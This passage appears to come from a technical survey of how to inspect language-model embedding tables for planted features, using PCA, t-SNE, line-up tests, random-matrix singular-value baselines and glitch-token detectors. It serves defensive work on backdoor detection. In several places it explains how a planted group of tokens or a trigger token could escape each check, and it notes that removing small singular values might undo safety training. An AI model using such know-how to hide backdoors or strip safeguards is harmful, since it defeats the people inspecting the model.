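*Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* describes a PCA plot of BERT's table that resembled Pac-Man with a tuft of hair. When the author showed it in a talk, someone asked what the tuft was, and the author hadn't checked. An interactive version of the plot, which displays the token at each point, showed that the tuft consisted of numbers. BERT's vocabulary has every one-digit and two-digit number, 258 three-digit numbers and 304 four-digit ones, most of them years from the past five centuries. In other projections the years form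 a long curve. A random table with BERT's mean and covariance would be as wide overall as BERT's in every direction but would have no tuft, so comparison with even that stricter baseline would have flagged a harmless group.

Two axes also leave out most of the table's variance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted a language model's 768-dimensional vectors for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. The first two components carried 6.6% of the variance, which is over 20 times the random figure. They recommend plotting later pairs of components as well, since points that overlap in one pair may be far apart in another.

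This is a serious limitation when looking for planted features. If someone moves ten of GPT-2's rows by a full row length, 27.7σ, in the same new direction, the variance along that direction rises by about (10/50,257) × 768σ² ≈ 0.15σ², compared with an average of σ² per direction. The leading components of a trained table have much more variance than that, so the ten rows would probably look ordinary in the main plot, even though they are far from all the others.

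### How t-SNE and UMAP build a layout

Methods based on neighbours can reveal small groups that PCA hides. The best known are t-SNE and UMAP, which place the points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the table stay close on the page. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. For each row xᵢ, the program gives every other row xⱼ a weight

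p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2hᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2hᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all rows except i. It adjusts the width hᵢ until the weights are spread over roughly a chosen number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50. It then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, for n rows. On the page, points yᵢ and yⱼ have a similarity qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The program moves the points to reduce

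Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

which is large when neighbours in the table are far apart on the page.

UMAP starts from a graph that links each row to its nearest neighbours. Linked points attract each other and all points repel each other until the layout settles. de Bodt and colleagues also describe t-SNE in terms of attraction and repulsion, and attribute UMAP's more compact clusters to its stronger attraction.

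### Clusters in noise and outliers in the crowd

A random table can look clustered in these layouts. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian. At perplexity 2 the plot has distinct clumps, because t-SNE tries to keep each point close to about two neighbours, which are near it only by chance. At perplexity 30 the points are spread almost evenly. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the most striking plot could easily choose the one with clumps.

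The formula for p(j|i) also explains why t-SNE exaggerates weak clusters. If every squared distance increases by the same amount C, the factor exp(−C/2hᵢ²) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The layout therefore ignores any distance that all pairs have in common, which in high dimensions is most of the distance. Two random rows with d = 768 are about 39σ apart, and this varies by only about σ from pair to pair, but t-SNE draws these small differences as if they were the whole distance. Bergam and colleagues used this to build an impostor of a real data set of 2,638 cells. The impostor's clusters were barely separated, but its t-SNE plot was essentially the same as the original's.

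Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* plots two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, and they come out about the same size because t-SNE adapts the kernel width hᵢ to the local density. Distances between clusters can also be meaningless, and a perplexity that represents them well with 50 points per cluster can fail with 200.

t-SNE's treatment of outliers may be its worst defect for finding planted features. The weights p(j|i) add up to 1 however remote row i is, so even a very distant row has neighbours that pull it towards the other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, no finished t-SNE layout can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the region the other points occupy. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds,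 t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

A few central points can hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their mean. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though not from the PCA plot. A single such point affected UMAP less, but several could still distort its clusters. Rows near the centre of an embedding table, whether there by accident or by design, might have a similar effect. Near-copies are another risk. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that duplicating outliers changed the clusters in a t-SNE plot. It seems sensible to remove known padding rows first and plot them separately.

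Repeating the layout with new random seeds doesn't expose all of these errors. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a three-dimensional Gaussian. The layouts were almost identical, and all had the same false dense patches, because UMAP was fitting random variation in that one sample. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run, then taking the median layout, reduced the problem.

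The plots are still useful. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE displays clusters that are separated well enough, and the clusters in the Wikipedia plots matched real topics such as video games and mathematics. De Bodt and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses and advise testing each hypothesis on the original vectors. Anyone who sees an isolated group of tokens in a plot should therefore measure their distances in all 768 dimensions.

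### The line-up test

The inspector can also learn what a method does to noise by running the same procedure on baseline tables, with the same number of rows, centring, perplexity and stopping rule. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, suggest looking at a series of such null plots before the real one, to learn which patterns one tends to see in noise. They call this exercise the Rorschach, after the inkblot test.

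They turn the comparison into a statistical test with a line-up, modelled on the police procedure. A program makes 19 null plots and puts the real plot among them at a random position. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the most unusual of the 20. If the real table were another draw from the baseline, the viewer would pick its plot with probability 1/20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The viewer needn't know in advance what to look for, which is an advantage over a numerical test when nobody knows what form a planted feature would take.

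Several viewers can give stronger evidence. If K people judge independently, the probability that at least k of them pick the real plot by luck is

Σ C(K, j) (1/20)ʲ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from K. With five viewers, two correct picks have a probability of about 0.023 and three about 0.0012. These figures are somewhat optimistic. As *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) points out, the plots in a line-up create dependence between the viewers' choices. If the real plot happens to look odd by chance, it looks odd to everyone. Running many line-ups also raises the risk of a false alarm. With one viewer and a separate line-up for each of five kinds of plot, the chance of at least one lucky pick is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the picks are independent.

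The rules are easy to break. Buja and colleagues allow an inspector to be the viewer only once, because remembering the real plot spoils any second attempt. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises displays that give the real data its own colour, because the viewer should have to identify the data by its pattern alone. *EVM* (2023) notes that impartial viewers are hard to recruit and good null plots are hard to make.

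The main difficulty with an embedding table is choosing the null plots. If they showed independent Gaussian numbers, a viewer would pick out GPT-2's PCA plot at once because its tokens form two clouds. Clean fine-tunes make a more informative baseline, as in the ranking test, and 19 of them would supply the null plots.

An inspector who already has a list of suspicious tokens can make a different line-up without any other models. Every panel shows the same layout of the real table. One panel highlights the suspicious tokens, and each of the other 19 highlights a random group of the same size and similar frequency, using token number as a rough stand-in for frequency where the tokenizer permits it. A correct pick suggests that the suspicious tokens are arranged differently from ordinary groups. The list must not be drawn from the plot itself, because a group chosen for being clumped will stand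 out anyway. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) says that an analyst wouldn't normally use a line-up where a conventional test exists. Here, the average distance between the listed tokens would provide such a test.

Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) stress in *Graphical Inference for Infovis* that a viewer's failure to pick out the real plot is not evidence that the data fit the null hypothesis. Anomalous rows in an embedding table may stand out only in the 766 dimensions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

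## Testing singular values against random-matrix predictions

An embedding table's singular values cover all its dimensions, unlike a two-dimensional plot. Random-matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large matrices with random entries, predicts these values for a table of pure noise. It also predicts how strong a pattern planted in the noise must be to show up in the singular values.

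### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition writes a table E as a sum of d simple patterns:

E = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_d u_d v_dᵀ

Each vₖ is a direction in the embedding space, and each uₖ has one entry per token. All these vectors have length 1, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular value sₖ is the strength of the kth pattern, and the patterns are numbered from strongest to weakest.

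Token t's row has the coordinate sₖuₖ(t) along vₖ, so sorting the entries of uₖ ranks the tokens by how far they lie along that direction. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ reverses the ranking but leaves the pattern unchanged. Which end comes first is therefore arbitrary, and an inspector should read both.

If the inspector has subtracted the mean row μ from each row, the vₖ are the principal components and sₖ²/V is the variance along each. Otherwise, μ adds a pattern of strength ‖μ‖√V, which often accounts for most of the first singular value.

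### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a table of independent noise with standard deviation σ and fix any direction in advance. The rows' V coordinates along it form a vector whose length is about σ√V, or 224σ for GPT-2's shape, and this varies by only about 0.7σ. But v₁ is the direction with the greatest such length, and v_d the one with the smallest. Searching through all d dimensions for the extremes widens the range by about σ√d on each side, so the singular values lie between

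s₋ = σ(√V − √d) and s₊ = σ(√V + √d)

For GPT-2's shape, the range is 196σ to 252σ. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the density of singular values between these edges:

f(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πdσ²s)

The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but it is accurate enough for a 50,257 × 768 table. The largest singular value of a noise table this size would vary by only about 0.2σ from one table to another. The entries needn't be normally distributed, as long as they are independent, have mean zero and don't have very heavy tails.

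The inspector has to estimate σ, which is harder for a trained table. The squared singular values add up to the sum of all squared entries, so strong learned patterns inflate the standard deviation of the entries. If these patterns account for 20% of that sum, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 times the measured one. The predicted upper edge is then about 12% too high, and the test can miss moderately strong patterns that fall below it. *Diffract* (2026) takes the noise scale from a randomised copy of the matrix. If the copy contains the same entries in shuffled order, it has the same inflated standard deviation.

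### How strong a planted pattern must be

Suppose someone adds a single pattern τuvᵀ, of strength τ, to a table of noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed for a closely related problem that such a pattern doesn't move the largest eigenvalue until it passes a critical strength. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a corresponding result for the singular values of rectangular matrices. In the notation used here, the threshold for Gaussian noise is

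τ* = σ(Vd)^(1/4)

or about 79σ for GPT-2's shape. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, and its singular vectors carry almost no information about u and v. Above it, one singular value leaves the rest and settles near

s = √((τ² + Vσ²)(τ² + dσ²)) / τ

A pattern of strength 79σ can reach an edge at 252σ because the noise has a length of 224σ along v. The pattern is nearly perpendicular to this noise, so the squares of their lengths add, giving a combined length of about 238σ. The singular vector then tilts slightly towards directions where the noise happens to be large, which raises the length to 252σ.

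If k rows each have an extra component a along the same direction, the strength of the pattern is a√k. The component each row needs therefore depends on how many rows share it:

| Rows sharing the direction | Component needed in each | Share of a typical row's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8σ | 284% |
| 10 | 24.9σ | 90% |
| 50 | 11.1σ | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 9% |
| All 50,257, half of them in the opposite sense | 0.35σ | 1.3% |

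Singular values are thus sensitive to weak patterns across much of the vocabulary but poor at detecting changes to a few tokens. To be detected this way, a single row would need an extra component nearly three times as long as a typical row. A histogram of row lengths would reveal a much smaller change, since random rows differ in length by only about 0.7σ. In the earlier PCA example, ten rows each moved by a full row length, and these shifts have a combined strength of 88σ. Added to pure noise, they would produce a singular value of about 252.4σ, barely past the edge at 251.9σ.

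When a pattern is well above the threshold, the singular vectors also show its direction and which tokens share it. If the 50 rows share a component of 22.3σ, twice the minimum, the singular value rises to about 278σ. By Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas, the cosine between the recovered direction and the true one is about 0.95. The recovered u matches the true list of tokens less closely, with a cosine of 0.56, because noise spreads over all 50,257 entries. But the 50 altered tokens still have entries about 21 times the standard deviation of the others, so they would come first if the inspector sorted the tokens by the size of their entries.

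An inspector who already suspects these 50 tokens can detect a much smaller shared component. The average of 50 noise rows has a squared length of about 15.4σ², with a standard deviation of 0.8σ². A shared component of length 1.5σ adds about 2.3σ², or three standard deviations. This length is about a seventh of the length needed to detect the group from the singular values, because the inspector doesn't have to search for the group.

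### Why trained tables hide more

The threshold of 79σ applies only to a background of noise. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, computed the singular values of GPT-2's centred embedding table and found roughly 10 to 30 large ones clearly separated from the rest. A planted pattern that just passed the noise threshold would have to be distinguished from all of these. Adding one pattern to any table can move each singular value no further than the original value of its neighbour in the ranking, so a planted pattern of moderate strength may only shift a few values slightly, without creating a new outlier.

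Seddik describes the table as a few strong directions plus noise of equal strength in every direction. The evidence supports the strong directions better than the uniform noise. Seddik fitted the remaining singular values with a generalisation of the Marchenko–Pastur law that lets the noise differ between directions, and estimated the covariance from the same table. This baseline, like any that copies the table's covariance, should fit closely whether or not someone has planted a pattern.

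Word frequency may be one reason for the many strong directions. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) models the matrix made by replacing each word of a text with its vector. It assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, falling as a power of the word's rank, and that different words have nearly perpendicular vectors. A word that occurs n times then contributes a squared singular value of about n, so the singular values have a long tail, as the word frequencies do. Unlike an embedding table, which has one row per token, this matrix has a row for every occurrence of a word. But the table is trained on such texts, so it may well have some of the same unevenness.

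Heavy tails are also common in the matrices inside the layers. *Diffract* fits a power law to the large squared singular values λ, with density proportional to λ^(−α), and gives a range of 1.5 to 5 for α in well-trained models. It cites earlier evidence that better models tend to have smaller values of α, meaning heavier tails. A heavy tail is therefore a poor reason to suspect tampering.

### Departures at both ends of the spectrum

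Looking only for large singular values can also miss important structure. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) tested the matrices inside the layers of BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer first uses attention. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, and its value and output matrices determine what passes between them. A feedforward part then processes each position separately, with an up-projection to more coordinates and a down-projection back to the original number.

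The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge, while those of the attention-output matrices were mostly within the predicted range. In the feedforward parts of BERT and Pythia, some singular values also fell below the lower edge. This can happen only in a rectangular matrix, because a square matrix has a lower edge of zero. GPT-2's embedding table is far from square, so its lower edge is high, at 196σ. Its columns with an unusually small spread, mostly those that carry position information, could produce singular values below that edge.

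To find out whether the unusual directions had a function, Staats and colleagues compared them with the activations entering each matrix. They ran ordinary text through the model and computed the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance, which are the directions in which the activations vary independently. For each singular vector of the weight matrix, they recorded the largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, this maximum would be about 0.12. In a BERT up-projection, it exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. The weights therefore depart from randomness along directions in which the model's activations vary.

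In Pythia, the overlap at the upper end appeared within the first 1,000 training steps for every type of matrix, while the overlap at the lower end appeared only later. The attention-output matrix gained some overlap early and then lost it, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may not have looked random throughout.

Staats and colleagues then measured how removing parts of the spectrum affected perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in every matrix of the same type. Removing the largest 10% raised perplexity the most. In Pythia's up- and down-projections, removing the smallest 10% raised it more than removing a group from the middle, even though this changed the matrices least. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports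 that removing values outside the random-matrix range raised perplexity far more than removing values within it. After fine-tuning, the smallest 10% could be the third most influential of the ten groups.

In the fine-tuning experiment, Staats and colleagues trained BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest 10% of singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs. Removing the smallest 10% after fine-tuning instead made accuracy fall sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and suggest that removing these could undo a model's safety training.

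Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning after the removal let the model repair the damage. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also left the embedding weights alone, so it isn't direct evidence about the embedding table. Still, someone who plants a feature usually does so by fine-tuning, which is reason enough to examine the small singular values as well.

A matrix can be important even if its spectrum matches the random prediction. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier while keeping its weights very close to their random starting values. It reached 44% accuracy, compared with 53% for the same network trained normally. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers considerably reduced the first network's accuracy but hardly affected the second's. A model can therefore depend on small details of a matrix whose singular values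 look random, and a planted feature could depend on them too.

### Products of matrices need their own baseline

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent entries, but many matrices of interest in a model are products of other matrices, and their entries aren't independent. In GPT-2, an attention head compares two residual-stream vectors xᵢ and xⱼ by computing xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ, where the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K are each 64 × 768. The product W_QᵀW_K is 768 × 768, but at most 64 of its singular values are nonzero.

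Angerami (2026), in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, simulated this product for Gaussian matrices of GPT-2's dimensions. The squared singular values roughly followed the Marchenko–Pastur shape but extended beyond its upper edge, because W_Q and W_K each stretch some directions more than others. Where the directions they stretch most happen to coincide, the product is larger than expected from either matrix alone.

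The theory of products of random matrices gives the size of the error. For these dimensions, the largest singular value of the product is about 11% above the upper edge for a single 64 × 768 matrix with the same average squared singular value. For the product of two square matrices, the difference is 30%. Someone using the single-matrix formula would therefore report outliers even in an untrained attention head.

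Summary statistics have the same problem. Angerami uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially. With λₖ for the squared singular values, it is

(Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

The effective number of directions, divided by 64, equals 1 if all 64 directions are equally strong. It would be about 0.92 for a single random matrix and about 0.86 for the product of two, so comparing an untrained head with a single random matrix would wrongly suggest that the head concentrates on fewer directions than expected. Compared with the simulated product, most of GPT-2's heads were close to random, while heads in larger models used fewer directions. One head in GPT-2's layer 7 followed the random baseline closely, and one in layer 1 had several clear outliers. Heads within a layer also differed widely, so a layer's average isn't a good baseline for one head.

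The inspector couldn't have noticed the problem from a histogram of the entries. In *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, Angerami shows that the entries of a product of random matrices are almost exactly Gaussian at these sizes, because each is a sum of many small terms. A plain Gaussian is therefore a suitable baseline for the product's entries but not for its singular values.

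Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) proved in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the attention matrix, which contains the weights tokens give one another, also departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law when the query and key weights are random. They explain that earlier work treated the matrix's entries as independent and so assumed that it followed the law. Averages of token vectors over texts also depart from the law. Seddik shows that reusing the rows of one finite table adds a second source of noise, so even an unlimited number of texts can't reveal a sufficiently weak pattern in the table. When no formula is available, the inspector can simulate the whole calculation with random weights, as Angerami did.

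### Reading the leading directions as groups of words

When a singular value stands out, an inspector can look at which tokens produce it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) does this for the unembedding matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the model's final vector points along vₖ, token t's score is proportional to sₖuₖ(t), so the tokens with the largest entries in uₖ get the highest scores. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions, using five lines of code and without running the models.

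Many of the lists are easy to recognise. In GPT-OSS, the list for the first direction is mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", while later lists are mostly capitalised programming terms, such as "INTERNAL" and "VALID", or numbers. One of Gemma's lists is mostly adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably", and another is mostly French plural adjectives. Gemma's most tightly grouped tokens are English words with the long s of old printed books, such as "myſelf" and "houſe". In Qwen, the tightest groups consist of Korean characters.

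Miyashita measured tightness by the average cosine between the rows of the 20 tokens, but didn't compare the results with random or shuffled tables. The formulas above supply part of the missing baseline:

| Model | Largest ÷ smallest singular value, pure noise | 1st ÷ 20th, measured | 2nd ÷ 20th, measured | Average tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.27 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.21 | 12.6 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
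| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.22 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 |

The lists reflect real structure. If the embedding table were random noise, all of its singular values (1,536 in Qwen's case) would lie within a factor of about 1.3 of each other. In each trained model, the 2nd through 20th singular values already cover a wider range. The tightness scores are also far above chance, since the 20 leading tokens of a random table would have an average cosine of only about 0.01.

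Differences between the models are harder to interpret, because Miyashita didn't subtract the mean row, so anisotropy inflates the tightness scores. We can roughly estimate this effect from the sum of each token's absolute coordinates along all the singular directions, Σ sₖ|uₖ(t)|, which Miyashita also measures and which mostly reflects the row's length. If the coordinates are approximately normal, these sums imply that the first direction accounts for about 28% of the squared row length in Gemma, 14% in Qwen and 4% in GPT-OSS. If that direction is mainly the mean row, the average cosine between two arbitrary tokens would be about 0.28, 0.14 and 0.04, respectively. The average tightness scores rank the models in the same order and are about 0.1 higher in each. Anisotropy could therefore explain much of Gemma's apparent advantage.

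Miyashita introduced these totals to find glitch tokens and flagged every token more than two standard deviations below the mean. This rule selected 4.9% of GPT-OSS's vocabulary, including a known glitch token, and 3.9% of Qwen's. It selected 2.2% of Gemma's, about what it would select from any normal distribution.

### What the word groups reveal about training data

Miyashita concludes that the word groups reveal what text a model was trained on, and that Gemma's training data must have included many digitised old books. The singular values alone can't establish this. Each token has one row however often it occurs in the training text, so a group's strength, a√k, depends on how many vocabulary entries it contains and how far they extend along a common direction. The vocabulary comes from the tokenizer, which may have been built from different text than the model was trained on. The long-s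 words therefore show that such spellings were common in the tokenizer's data, but not necessarily in the model's.

The tightness of the group may even be evidence that its tokens were rare in training. The long-s tokens lead three different directions in Gemma, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.90, so their rows are nearly parallel. Land and Bartolo found that rows of an output matrix also become nearly parallel when their tokens hardly ever occur in training. Old spellings could have entered the vocabulary from scanned books that the developers later filtered out of the training data. Token counts from the training data would distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders don't have them for Gemma.

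Miyashita also found words in several of Qwen's lists that he considered too offensive to publish. He takes their presence in leading directions as a sign that they were over-represented in the training data. These lists were loose, with average cosines below 0.20, and mixed unrelated languages and subjects. The 30 lists contain at most 600 tokens, about 0.4% of Qwen's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has many offensive entries, some would appear in almost any selection of this size. Shuffling the rows among the tokens many times would show how many offensive words to expect by chance. Since the words are unpublished, readers can't make this comparison from the paper alone.

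Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives firmer results. In Gemma, every tightness score changed by less than 0.003 and the word groups stayed the same, so fine-tuning hardly affected this matrix. In Qwen, the offensive words appeared in both versions, so instruction tuning didn't introduce them. Miyashita also reports that tuning reorganised Qwen's directions. For example, the second direction favoured brackets before tuning and words from several languages afterwards.

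This second finding is less certain, because Qwen's 2nd to 20th singular values decline gradually from 22.9 to 14.3. When neighbouring singular values are this close, a small change to the matrix can mix their directions or swap their order. Reversing a direction's sign would also swap the two ends of its list, and Miyashita read only one end. Decomposing the weight difference avoids comparing two unstable lists.

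Qwen's singular values also show that a planted group of tokens can be harder to find in a trained matrix than in noise. Fifty tokens sharing a new direction would each need a component of about 2.0 along it to match the 20th singular value. That is more than twice the length of a typical row, which is about 0.9 by the same rough estimate as before. In pure noise of the same shape, 45% of a row's length would be enough. An inspector who reads only the leading word groups could therefore miss a planted group almost five times as strong as the noise formula would require.

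## Testing single tokens by length, neighbours and local dimension

Singular values rarely reveal one or a few odd rows, so an inspector also has to test each row separately, usually using the rest of the table as the baseline. The best-understood odd rows belong to under-trained tokens, which occur in almost every model.

### The discovery of glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding such tokens by accident while clustering the GPT-2 vocabulary with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that each row is close to one of them. They looked up the token closest to each centre, expecting a typical member of the cluster, but the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", came up in run after run. Even when one of these was the closest token to a centre, it seldom belonged to that centre's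 cluster.

Many of these tokens were among the closest to the mean of the whole table. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest rows. High-dimensional geometry probably explains the pattern. The members of a loose cluster all lie far from its centre, in different directions, while the centre is an average and lies fairly close to the table's mean. A row near that mean can therefore be closer to the centres of many clusters than any of their members are, although it can belong to only one cluster.

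When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins ran a similar test on a GPT-3 model with all 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that the model had failed on. ChatGPT failed on 374 of them. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of these as "merely confused", often because ChatGPT completed a word fragment, such as "ysics" to "physics". The other 133 caused stalling, insults or unrelated words. Many of the strings looked like text from online shops, game logs and Reddit. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that such text was used to build the tokenizer but was mostly missing from the model's more selective training data.

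### Indicators for tied and untied tables

Land and Bartolo turned this into an automatic search in 2024. In an untied embedding table, where unused rows keep their small initial values or shrink, they rank tokens by row length and start with the shortest. In a tied table, where training pushes unused rows in a common direction, they need a reference. They average the rows of a set R of tokens known to be unused:

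u = (1/|R|) Σ Eₜ, summed over the tokens t in R

Each token's indicator is then its cosine distance from this average:

1 − (Eₜ · u) / (‖Eₜ‖ ‖u‖)

A small value means that the row points the same way as the unused rows. Padding rows, entries reserved for later use, and tokens for the single bytes F5 to FF (in hexadecimal) can serve as the reference. Those bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text.

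Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test them by prompting. Their prompts contain repetitive text that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a candidate as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. They leave out incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces, because these are unsuitable for automatic prompts.

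The training data of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo v1.7 are public, which allowed a thorough check. The indicators tracked how often each token had occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Prompting with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 ranked highest by the row-length indicator. Testing only those 993 would therefore have found 92% of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the prompting.

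The number of confirmed tokens depends heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data set as the model, had 10. GPT-J 6B, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200. Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Gemma 2B had 3,161, and Land and Bartolo report that many under-trained tokens in the Gemma family contain the long s, as in "müſſen". This supports the suspicion that the tight groups of long-s words in Gemma-2-2B's output matrix reflect tokens that were rare in training, rather than a large number of old books in the training text.

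Checking row lengths and prompting the model can both give misleading results. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix instead of row lengths. In Pythia, weight decay affected only rows in use, so the lengths of unused rows stayed well above zero, though they were still short enough to detect. Prompting can also wrongly flag a token. Jamba's start-of-text token had clearly appeared in training, but the model gave it a probability of about 10⁻⁸ as an output, presumably because it only ever appears as input.

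### Searching by behaviour

Later detectors rely more on what the model does with a token. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain when it has to repeat them. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the model's predictions,

H(t) = −Σ P(v|t) log P(v|t), summed over all vocabulary tokens v

which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The search starts from the shortest row and takes its 32 nearest neighbours. From the gradient of H, it estimates which eight of them have the highest entropy, tests those eight, and moves to the one with the highest measured value. To count as a glitch token, a candidate must fail to be repeated under three different prompts.

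Across ten models, this search found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 candidates, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's indicators. It did better on Mistral 7B (219 against 110) but worse on Llama 3.1 8B (568 against 664). A third method, GlitchHunter, looks for clusters of glitch tokens in the embedding table and averaged only 41, so clustering alone is evidently a weak way to identify them.

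*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also cites GlitchProber, which detects and repairs glitch tokens through the model's activations, and GlitchQuiz, which asks a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Tang and colleagues tested ten models on these three tasks, using every token in each model's vocabulary, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of them. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral 7B.

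These rates are more than ten times the usual share of under-trained tokens, mainly because the definition is much broader. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the counting task, which is hard for language models in general. Without those tokens, the rate would still be above 8% in every model. A failed repetition or spelling test is therefore too common to suggest tampering by itself.

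Tang and colleagues also give a way to tell a faulty token from difficult text. They replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string, choosing the sequence by how well the model handled it. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. In those cases the model could process the string, so the original token was the problem.

Text-embedding models also have odd tokens. *Sticking to the Mean* found 868 in 40 models by repeatedly inserting tokens into sentences and checking whether the similarity scores moved towards a fixed value. Many were special or unused tokens, but the examples also include ordinary words such as "velvet" and "hello", which are unlikely to be under-trained.

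All of these methods are meant to find accidental anomalies. If someone plants a backdoor by training a model on a rare trigger token, that training may lengthen the token's embedding row and teach the model to handle the token reliably. The token could then look less anomalous than before.

### Estimating dimension from two distances

A token's neighbours also show how the embeddings around it are arranged. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because an ant on its surface can move in only two independent directions. Similarly, the rows of an embedding table might lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the table has columns. A token could then count as an anomaly if the intrinsic dimension around it is unusual.

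The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each row to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that rows are spread evenly over a surface of dimension d. The surface area within distance r of a row is then proportional to rᵈ. Once r₂ is fixed, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance, so the probability that r₁ is less than r₂/x is x⁻ᵈ. The logarithm of r₂/r₁ therefore averages 1/d, and for N rows the estimate is

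d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

using natural logarithms. If every row had a ratio of 1.07, the estimate would be 1/log(1.07), or about 15. If every ratio were 1.002, it would be about 500. Whether the second neighbour is 7% or 0.2% farther away than the first thus makes the difference between a small dimension and an enormous one.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only each point's two nearest neighbours because curvature and uneven density affect a small neighbourhood less. It also recommends repeating the estimate on random subsamples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which it stays constant. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* describes a variant that sorts the ratios of second- to first-neighbour distance, discards the largest, and fits a line to the rest.

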